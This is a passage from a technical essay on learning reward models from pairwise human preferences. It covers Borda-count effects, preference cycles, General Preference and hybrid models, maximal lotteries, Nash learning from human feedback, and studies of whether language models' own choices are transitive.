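Near-copies of an answer have a similar effect. Suppose people choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, and B over C 70% of the time. If each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 110, so A comes first. If we add two paraphrases of C that people treat exactly like C, A wins 240 and B wins 250, so B comes first. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem with chatbots because the answers being compared are sampled from a language model, which often gives the same answer in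 different words. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the scores then depend on how similarity is measured.

With real data, a reward model's accuracy can depend on where the comparisons come from. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on general-purpose requests. The models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety were right 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 78% and 82% for the other two. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the choice of pairs may explain only part of the gap.

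A neural network adds another complication because it can't set each answer's score separately. Suppose a reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant. Everyone prefers a 100-word answer to a 200-word one, and a 1,000-word answer to both. The best fit adds 0.39 points for every 100 words, because the preferred answer is much longer in two of the three comparisons. The model therefore scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, even though everyone prefers the shorter answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that linear reward models can make such errors with the logistic loss and many others.

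### Equal value or a hidden difference

The learner treats a vote of 52.5% to 47.5% as a sign that two answers are nearly equal. Xing argues that they may instead differ in a way that is hard to see. One answer could be fluent but subtly misleading, for instance, and few annotators have time to check. Xing writes the log odds of choosing x over y as

$$\ell_{xy} = \beta_{xy}(v_x - v_y) + \eta_{xy},$$

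where $v_x$ is the value that an annotator would give x after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta_{xy}$, which is never negative, measures how much of the difference in value gets through to the choice. The last term, $\eta_{xy}$, covers habits that have nothing to do with value, such as picking the first answer or the one with a familiar format. The form of the equation comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information.

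The ranking reversal above could arise as follows if A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0:

| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |

Xing gives an example with the same structure. A is the best answer, but its advantages are hard to notice, while B is obviously better than C. In each pair, the majority prefers the better answer, but the fitted scores still rank B first.

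The same votes also fit A being worth 1.1, which would make A and B almost equal in value. Without the habit term, any values that agree with the direction of the votes fit, because we can choose the multipliers to match. With the habit term, any values fit, even ones that make C the best. We can't choose between these explanations by collecting more votes of the same kind or using a larger neural network. We need another assumption or another kind of data.

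Low attention also makes votes less informative. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of votes any method needs to identify the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error. The bound is 4 votes if the log odds in favour of the better answer are 1, and 325 if they are 0.1. For small log odds, halving the attention multiplier roughly quadruples the bound.

Unequal attention alone can't produce a preference cycle. If the habit term is zero and the difference in value always has some effect on the choice, the majority always favours the answer with the higher value. The majorities are therefore transitive, and only the strengths of the preferences fail to add up along a chain. In this model, a cycle requires habits that vary from pair to pair.

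Xing suggests recording how long annotators take, and supports this with an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference between their distances from the target. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of that difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The effect of a given difference on the log odds also varied sixfold between participants.

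These were simple visual judgments, though, and none involved a large difference that people tend to miss. An annotator might be just as slow when the important difference is hard to find as when there isn't one, or she might choose quickly because she has noticed only the formatting. The experiment shows that response times contain extra information about clearly visible differences, but not that they can reveal hidden ones.

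### Training a network on a loop

In a toy experiment, a researcher trained a neural network with the logistic loss on comparisons between the items of an ordered list. After 20,000 training steps, the loss was close to zero and the scores rose by nearly equal amounts from one item to the next. The network still recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. When the preferences included a cycle, the network learned a reasonable approximation of the order, but its scores near the cycle were closer together.

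The experimenter found the squeezing of scores promising because two options that someone can't reliably tell apart may have almost the same utility. If so, the gaps between scores would measure differences in utility for options that are sometimes confused, without the lottery questions normally used to calibrate a utility function.

The equal steps between scores can't be evidence of how strongly the agent prefers each item. An agent who likes the last item a thousand times more than all the others would have given exactly the same answers. When someone follows a fixed ranking without error, no finite set of scores fits their answers best, so the equal spacing came from the network and the training.

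Commenters asked why the experiment needed a neural network, since a table with one score per item, or an Elo-style rating, would be enough. The experimenter agreed that the network was overkill for a short list, but said it can also score new items that resemble the old ones, which a table can't do. That is a good reason to use networks in reward models, but it doesn't explain the squeezing, which a table also produces.

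We can check this with an agent who chooses between pairs of Tversky's five gambles. She always chooses the gamble with the larger prize, which ranks them a, b, c, d, e, except that she chooses e over a. Gambles a and b win three comparisons each, c wins two, and d and e win one each. The fitted scores are 1.01 for a and b, 0 for c, and −1.01 for d and e. The learner predicts that she will choose a over b half the time, although she always does, and a over e 88% of the time, although she never does.

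This agent is never confused. The scores of a and b are equal because a and b have the same number of wins, and they would be equal however much more she liked a. The experimenter's interpretation is more plausible when errors are random and more common between options of similar value, as in the simplest form of Thurstone's model. Even then, the gaps between scores don't measure how much someone would risk, and the child who hesitates between a bicycle and a pony may not find them almost equally good.

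The experimenter also asked how inconsistent preferences must become before we can't infer a utility function from them. One commenter replied that there is no such point and that the approximation just gets worse. The experimenter then proposed comparing the learned function with a coin toss. For the agent with the five gambles, the average loss is 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, so the scores still predict its preferences better than chance. In a symmetric cycle, the learned function is equivalent to a coin toss. The same commenter doubted that we should approximate highly inconsistent preferences at all, and suggested that an AI system might point out the inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them.

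### Pooling annotators

Developers usually train one reward model on labels from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is invisible to the model, such as who the annotator was and what instructions she followed. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, which is how often each option is preferred to the others on average. The proof is the argument about wins given above.

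The Borda count can disagree with majority preference even when each annotator has a transitive ranking and the majorities contain no cycle. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But B wins 145 of every 200 comparisons it appears in, while A wins 110, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that people will choose B over A 63% of the time, although 55% prefer A.

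Whether this is a mistake depends on what we want. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and note the usual complaint that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count, including the failure to pick an option that beats all the others.

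They also inherit its openness to manipulation. If the 55% who want A pretend to prefer C to B, B wins only 90 comparisons, C wins 100, and A comes first with 110.

Some developers replace the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The learner then ranks answers by the number of majorities they win, which voting theorists call the *Copeland rule*. A would win in the example. In a cycle among three answers, each wins one majority, so they all tie. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a recent proof that reweighting the logistic loss can also make the scores agree with the majorities. This agreement is possible only when the majorities don't form a cycle.

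None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for students from low-income families, while the few who need the grant would benefit enormously. The learner gives information about the grant a low score, even though its average utility across all users is high. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone.

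They also studied a real case of hidden context. In a public dataset of conversations, annotators had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
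|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses a model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement depended on the cautious scoring, since with ordinary scoring the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard reward model did.

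Another approach is to model the annotators. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability along with the scores, so that careless annotators count for less. This makes sense if there is one correct set of scores that some annotators report badly. But if annotators disagree about what is good, such a method could treat a minority with different values as unreliable.

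According to Halpern and colleagues, if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Telling these populations apart requires knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of annotator there are and how common each type is.

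## Can a model keep the cycles, and what should it then choose?

A reward model can't represent a preference cycle because it gives each answer a single number, but a model that scores pairs of answers can. If every answer loses to some other answer, though, even a perfect model of the preferences doesn't determine which answer to give.

### Scoring pairs instead of options

In the 1980s, the mathematician Peter Fishburn developed a theory that assigns utilities to pairs of options. A *skew-symmetric bilinear utility* is a function φ(x, y) that is positive when the agent prefers x to y. "Skew-symmetric" means φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). "Bilinear" means we compare two lotteries by averaging φ over independent draws, one from each. If φ(x, y) = U(x) − U(y), the average is the difference between the lotteries' expected utilities, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is a special case. The function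 ψ in regret theory is also skew-symmetric.

Suppose an agent has φ(A, B) = 0.2, φ(B, C) = 0.1 and φ(C, A) = 0.05. Her preferences form a cycle, and they also violate the substitutability axiom. Compare a lottery that gives A 10% of the time and C otherwise with one that gives B 10% of the time and C otherwise. She prefers A to B, but the average is

$$0.01 \times 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.05 - 0.09 \times 0.1 = -0.0115,$$

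so she prefers the lottery with B. The rare prize nearly always faces C, and B does better against C than A does.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a recent method for modelling preferences between chatbot answers back to this theory. The method is the *General Preference Model*, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced. A neural network turns each answer into a vector v instead of a score. In the simplest version the vectors lie in a plane, and the log odds of choosing x over y are

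$$\ell_{xy} = v_x \cdot W v_y, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the vectors have length 1, the log odds that x beats y equal the sine of the angle counterclockwise from x to y. An answer therefore beats any answer less than 180° ahead of it more often than not. If A, B and C are 120° apart, each beats the next with log odds of sin 120° = 0.866, or 70% of the time. The vectors represent this cycle exactly, whereas the best-fitting scores would be equal for all three answers.

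The Bradley–Terry model is another special case, because the formula gives $s_x - s_y$ when $v_x = (s_x, 1)$. With vectors of length 1, a ranking becomes points along a short arc, where the sine is nearly proportional to the angle.

For more complicated preferences, the model uses several planes and adds up the results. A separate part of the network sets the weight of each plane based on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes the model can reproduce any set of log odds. For an even number of answers, it needs no more coordinates than there are answers.

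A network that takes two answers together as input and predicts the winner can represent cycles too. But it has to run once for every pair (4,950 runs for 100 answers), and its prediction can depend on which answer comes first. The General Preference Model runs once per answer, and swapping two answers only reverses the sign of the log odds.

To test the General Preference Model, Zhang and colleagues made cycles from a dataset that rates answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They chose three answers to a prompt and compared each pair on a different criterion, so that each answer beat the next and the last beat the first. The model predicted 100% of the choices in all four datasets they built this way, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. Bradley–Terry models give each answer a single score, so they can get at most two of the three choices in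 such a cycle right. This shows that the General Preference Model can learn a cycle, but no annotator had expressed these preferences.

### Adding a score back

Now suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C. No vector in the plane can represent it. The vectors of A, B and C add up to zero, so D's log odds against them must also add up to zero:

$$v_D \cdot W v_A + v_D \cdot W v_B + v_D \cdot W v_C = v_D \cdot W(v_A + v_B + v_C) = 0.$$

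If D beats one of A, B and C, it must lose to another. In a second plane, we could give A, B and C the same vector and place D 90° behind it, so that D beats all three.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that one plane can never hold both a cycle and an answer that beats everything in it. They also argue that, for any fixed number of planes, some cycles leave no room for such an answer. Their example arranges a cycle identically in every plane. The same log odds would fit into one plane, leaving another free for the answer that beats the cycle, so the example shows only that a bad arrangement can leave no room. More complicated patterns of log odds can need every plane, though, and the limit does hold for those.

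Their *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model* gives each answer an ordinary score as well as a vector:

$$\ell_{xy} = (s_x - s_y) + v_x \cdot W v_y.$$

If A, B and C have scores of 0 and D has a score of 2, D beats each of them with log odds of at least 1, because the second term can't be lower than −1. The cycle among A, B and C doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Half of the six pairs involve the dominant answer. The hybrid model and a General Preference Model with two planes learned those pairs first, which took their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the first pairs faster and ended up more accurate. A General Preference Model with only one plane failed to learn the cycle.

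The formula resembles the split into transitive and cyclic parts, but the scores contain all of the ranking only if the vectors average zero, which training doesn't guarantee. In one trained model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half as long as a single vector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may therefore contain some of the ranking, so we can't use the size of the vector term to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

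### What a one-point gain shows

Huang and colleagues also trained the three kinds of model on about 80,000 real comparisons, starting from two language models, and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Preference model | Average score, Gemma-2B | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 |
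| Hybrid, score and one plane | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, score and two planes | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The best hybrid model beats the best alternative by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. These gains aren't evidence of cycles, because the benchmark's correct answers contain none. A typical question offers four answers, and the model must rank the right one above the other three. A Bradley–Terry model could do this for every such question by giving the right answer the highest score.

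The gains are also uneven. On Llama, the hybrid model scores 3.8 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model on factual accuracy and 4.4 points lower on mathematics. Huang and colleagues highlight its results on questions with several equally good answers, but that test has 102 questions, and on Llama the hybrid model leads by one.

Changes in design had effects of similar size. When the researchers stopped the prompt from adjusting the weight of the vector term, the one-plane hybrid on Gemma lost 1.14 points, but the two-plane hybrid on Llama gained 0.37. The simplest explanation is that the extra outputs make the network slightly easier to train. Zhang and colleagues had found a larger gain with Gemma on an earlier version of the benchmark, from 74.9% to 82.3%, but Llama improved only from 90.6% to 91.9%. To find out whether the vectors capture real cycles, we would need prompts for which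 people had compared at least three answers with one another.

Results from training chatbots are no clearer. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a reference model. Chatbots trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, they were ahead in only two.

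Huang and colleagues got their best results by changing the weights of the two terms during training. In round t, the score difference has weight $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the vector term has weight $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$, so the vector term has no weight in the first round and about a quarter of the other term's weight in the third and last. With the Llama preference model, this schedule had a length-corrected win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.6% for equal weights and 38.7% when the two weights were swapped. They interpret this as a reason to teach general quality before finer points of style, but it also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the ranking given by the score difference.

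### A lottery that no option beats

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 55%. Subtracting one half from each probability gives the three values of φ in the earlier example. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A would win 115 times, C 95 and B 90. Scores fitted to these comparisons would rank A highest, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score would give answer A, even though 55% of people prefer C to A.

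Every single answer loses to another in this way, but a lottery over them need not. A *von Neumann winner* is a lottery that wins at least half the time, on average, against every option. If $q_x$ is the chance of drawing x, we need

$$\sum_x q_x\,p_{xy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{for every option } y,$$

where an option wins half the time against itself. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a lottery exists for any finite set of options.

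In the example, the lottery must include all three options. Without C, it would have to be all A in order not to lose to A, and then it would lose to C. The other two cases work the same way. The lottery also can't win more than half the time against any of the three, because it would then win more than half the time against itself. So it must tie with each of them:

- **Against A:** B loses by 0.2 and C wins by 0.05, so $0.05\,q_C = 0.2\,q_B$ and C must be four times as likely as B.
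- **Against B:** A wins by 0.2 and C loses by 0.1, so $0.2\,q_A = 0.1\,q_C$ and C must be twice as likely as A.

The probabilities are therefore 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. They also produce a tie against C, which beats A by 0.05 and loses to B by 0.1. Each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. C has the highest probability because the only option that beats it, B, loses heavily to A.

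*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends this rule for chatbots. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*, and it goes back to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. It would therefore pick A in the earlier example where 55% of annotators put A first but the reward model scored B higher.

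The lottery also solves the problem that near-copies cause for fitted scores. If we add two paraphrases of C that people treat exactly like C, the three versions share C's 4/7 chance, and the chances of A and B don't change. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind that meets the main conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem when those conditions are adapted to lotteries.

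But the lottery can be very sensitive to small errors. If people choose C over A 50.1% of the time, the lottery picks A with a probability of about 33% and C with a probability of about 66%. If the figure is 49.9% instead, A beats both of the others and the lottery picks A every time. The fitted scores barely differ between the two cases. An estimate from 100 votes has a standard error of about five percentage points, so we would need far more data to know which lottery is right.

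### Learning by playing against oneself

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains chatbots towards this lottery. Developers train a network to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then treat the choice of answers as a game between two chatbots, each trying to give answers that people prefer to the other's. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither chatbot can do better by changing its own behaviour. If training doesn't penalise a chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour, then at equilibrium it gives each answer with the probability that answer has in a von Neumann winner.

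In practice there usually is a penalty. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, gives the objective as

$$p(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player, π, tries to make this large, and the second, π′, tries to make it small. The first term is π's average win rate. The KL divergences measure how far each player has moved from a reference model, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty and the way we measure a win both affect the result:

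| What the players maximise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Log odds of winning | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| Number of majorities won | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability of winning, with a penalty (τ = 0.1) | 44% | 21% | 35% |

The last row assumes that the reference model gives the three answers equally often. The penalty moves the lottery partway back towards equal shares, and A becomes the most common answer again. Zhang and colleagues' own training method uses log odds.

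*Self-play* methods need only one chatbot, which competes against its own current version. In the method that Huang and colleagues build on, the chatbot writes five answers to each prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would win against the others. Training then changes the probability of each answer according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,p(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

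where η sets the size of the step. If A, B and C start out equally likely, they win 55%, 47% and 48% of the time, so A becomes more common. That helps C, which beats A. Once C is common, B does well, and then A again. The chatbot can keep circling like this without settling down.

The proofs in Zhang and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' papers avoid this by averaging the chatbot over all rounds. The bound on the average's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. But both teams ran only three rounds, and they benchmarked the chatbot after a particular round, not the average.

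Later work tries to make the latest version converge. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) takes a trial step, works out the best direction from there, and then takes the real step from the starting point. Raheja and Pochhi report that it converges without averaging. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but finds that it may be unstable. It proposes a more stable version that solves a series of easier games, each keeping the chatbot close to its previous position.

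These proofs mostly assume the preferences are known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that a chatbot that learns the preferences during training must deliberately try uncertain answers, or it may never find one that beats its usual choice.

### Does the lottery protect minorities?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) see the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without exact ties or a penalty, Nash learning gives more than one answer exactly when no answer beats all the others. A chatbot that fully maximises a reward model tends to give only the highest-scoring answer.

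They also argue that the probability of at least one cycle rapidly approaches one as the number of possible answers grows. They assume that at least three annotators each draw a random ranking, and that no answer is more than a fixed factor more popular than another. Under the same assumptions, the chance that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

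This is less surprising than it sounds, because cycles can arise by chance. If three annotators rank answers completely at random, any three answers have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so we would expect six or seven cycles. Real annotators agree about many bad answers, which makes cycles less common than in random rankings. The theorem doesn't establish whether the cycles are strong, or whether they would remain if we asked more people.

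The lottery also gives minorities only limited protection. If there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer the first, the lottery always gives the first. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different payoff could make a chatbot's answers match a target distribution that reflects the diversity of people's preferences. They proved that no payoff that is a smooth function of the choice probabilities guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches the target, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

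But they also show that the game still picks an answer that beats all the others if we replace the probabilities with almost any payoffs that preserve who wins. If the payoffs also treat wins and losses symmetrically, the lottery contains only answers from the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Log odds meet both conditions. The preference model can therefore be wrong about how strong the preferences are, as long as it predicts every majority correctly. That is hard to ensure when a majority is as narrow as the one for C over A.

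### Whether to randomise

The lottery's guarantee is most useful against an opponent. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to anyone who notices, and randomising prevents this. A person who asks a chatbot for advice isn't trying to find an answer that beats the one she gets. If the rival answer is drawn at random from A, B and C, A wins 55% of the time, while the lottery (the von Neumann winner) wins only 50%. The lottery is better than A only if we judge each by how it does against its strongest rival. Whichever answer the chatbot draws, there is another that most people prefer to it.

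Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three people whose favourite colours are red, green and blue and whose majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model should give the colours equal scores, but random variation in training will probably put one slightly ahead, and the chatbot may then choose it nearly every time. They argue that an equal lottery over the colours represents the group better, and it does prevent that random variation from determining the choice. But each person gets her favourite colour only a third of the time, and a chatbot that knew who was asking could give it to her every time.

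A lottery doesn't protect a single person with cyclic preferences from exploitation. If the professor with three contracts drew contract B, he would still pay the dean to exchange it for A. To avoid this, he has to stick to the result of the draw, which again requires resolute choice.

A developer could also treat the answers in a cycle as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is safest or shortest. This seems reasonable when the cycle is symmetric, or so weak that it may be an error. In a lopsided cycle, it ignores useful information, such as the fact that 70% of people prefer A to B. The tie should include only the Smith set, so that it excludes answers that lose to every answer in the cycle.

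With fixed scores, two people who ask the same question can get the same answer, and developers can check that answer in advance. For medical or legal questions, these benefits may matter more than the answer losing a direct vote to another answer by 45% to 55%. But the highest-scoring answer can depend on which pairs people happened to compare and on how many near-copies there were.

If one person's preferences form a cycle and the decision matters, it makes sense to ask her to compare all three options together. This gives us information that pairwise comparisons can't, however many we collect. She may decide that one of her earlier answers was a mistake, or that she doesn't mind which option she gets. The way we ask can still bias her answer, and nobody can ask people to compare every set of answers a chatbot might give. If the cycle comes from pooling different people's votes, it is more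 useful to find out which answer suits the person using the chatbot.

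## Do language models have transitive preferences?

Researchers can put pairwise questions to language models as well as to people. In these studies, a model "prefers" x to y if it picks x more than half the time, regardless of how it arrives at its choice. If every question starts a new conversation, the model can't remember its earlier answers, so repeated answers are independent, which nobody can guarantee for people. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before writing one. If the answer has to be a single token, such as "A" or "B", researchers can often read the choice probability directly instead of repeating the question.

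### How often three options form a cycle

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer. The 500 states, each described briefly, included the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. Then they drew random sets of three states and measured how often the preferences formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of these sets. The models' rate fell as their scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models.

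The variety of the options makes this result easier to achieve. Three outcomes drawn from the list will often differ greatly in value, and a model is unlikely to give inconsistent answers when comparing a kayak with an asteroid. Even a 1% rate would still mean more than 200,000 cycles, because there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three of the 500 outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. They averaged the results over the two orders in which each pair could be presented. Their transitivity index uses only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as a over b and b over c. It is the share of those triples in which the third choice agrees with the chain, here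 a over c. Random choices would score 0.5 on average.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored 1.000. Seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table includes 0.857. These choices involve only two numbers, and a simple formula that rises with return and falls with risk explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the log odds of the seven models whose internal scores were available. Since the formula gives each portfolio one number, a model that follows it this closely can form cycles only when portfolios are nearly equal in value.

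Moral choices look harder. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested which of two acts five models judged morally worse. Each act was a one-sentence description of wrongdoing that violated one of seven moral principles. For example, a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel violates the principle of physical care, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team violates loyalty. The acts formed six groups of seven, ordered from most to least severe, and each group gave 21 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model and 60 sets in total.

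Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the 60 sets have weak or unstable rankings. But their full list of transitivity violations contains only 39 of the 2,100 triples, or 1.9%. The rate ranges from 0.5% for GPT-5.2 to 3.3% for Llama 4.

| Options | How the researchers treated order | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Any, chosen by coin toss | – | 25% |
| 500 states of the world, largest models | Pooled both orders | Under 1% |
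| Portfolios, 12 models | Averaged both orders | From 0% to at most 14.3% |
| Moral violations, five models | Kept the orders separate | 0.5% to 3.3% |

The figures for portfolios are upper limits because the index leaves out triples that can't be cycles. By this measure, the three studies roughly agree that cycles are rare. The conclusion about moral choices is pessimistic because the standard behind it requires more than a low rate of cycles.

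### Three tests of a whole ranking

Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each set. The least strict is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that the majority choices fit a single ranking of all seven acts. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed (60%). A set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle, and 15 of the 24 failing sets have exactly one cycle. Reversing a single preference would make each of those 15 transitive. If every triple had only a 1% chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, about 30% of sets would fail.

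A 60% pass rate is also far better than chance. Seven options allow 2,097,152 patterns of majority preference, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) are transitive. If the models had chosen at random, we would expect none of the 60 sets to pass.

The next test requires the model to follow one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Only eight sets passed (13%), and six of those came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the mild test in nine of its 12 sets but never passed this one. The 90% test measures decisiveness as well as transitivity, so someone with a fixed ranking who picks the higher-ranked option 80% of the time would always fail it. Wasson and colleagues suggest that it suits high-stakes settings where a protocol requires one ranking to be applied consistently.

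The last test is whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities. With seven options, the triangle inequality is necessary but no longer sufficient, so the researchers searched for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities. They found such weights for 13 sets (22%), none of which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 4.

A model can fail the mixture test and still have a clear ranking. Suppose a model chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 92% of the time. It passes the 90% test but fails the mixture test, because a mixture of orderings would require it to choose x over z at least 98% of the time. Some of the sets in the study also pass the 90% test and fail the mixture test. The mixture test is harder for a decisive model to pass than for an indecisive one, since a model that chose by coin toss would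 pass it.

The method also makes no allowance for chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested people, they could attribute most violations to the limited number of choices they had observed. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so there is no sampling error, and they count any violation larger than the calculation's rounding tolerance. Their preprint has a placeholder where the value of that tolerance should be. It also reports only whether each set passed, so some of the 47 failures could be small.

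More worryingly, swapping which act came first changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of seven acts, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst when the pairs were in their original order and second least bad when the order was reversed. Only GPT-5.2 was fairly stable, with the same results in both orders for three of its six groups.

A position bias can make a model's choices transitive even when they don't depend on the acts being compared. Suppose a model always picks the act listed first, and the researchers always list physical care before fairness, fairness before loyalty, and so on. Its choices then fit a single ranking perfectly, with physical care at the top, and pass even the strictest tests of transitivity. If the researchers reverse every pair, the choices pass the same tests but fit the opposite ranking.

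### What averaging does to cycles

To see how pooling affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test even though none of its separate sets of probabilities had.

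Opposite cycles can cancel out when averaged, as they did for the person whose cycle changed direction between sessions. If a model follows each link of a cycle 95% of the time in one set of questions and the reverse 95% of the time in another, both sets fail both tests, but the averages are all 50% and pass. Sets that fail the test for a mixture of orderings can therefore have an average that passes, but if every set passes, the average must too, because an average of such mixtures is also a mixture of orderings.

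For the weak test, averaging can also do harm. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two transitive sets:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | $x \succ y \succ z$ |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | $y \succ z \succ x$ |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | $x \succ y \succ z \succ x$ |

Llama 4 does seem to have intransitive preferences. Its averaged choices contain 11 cycles, although none of its separate sets of choices has more than five. Choosing by coin toss would produce about nine.

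For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking differs from the model's ranking in every individual set of questions. The paper says this is also true of GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show GPT-5.2 giving the averaged ranking in two sets.

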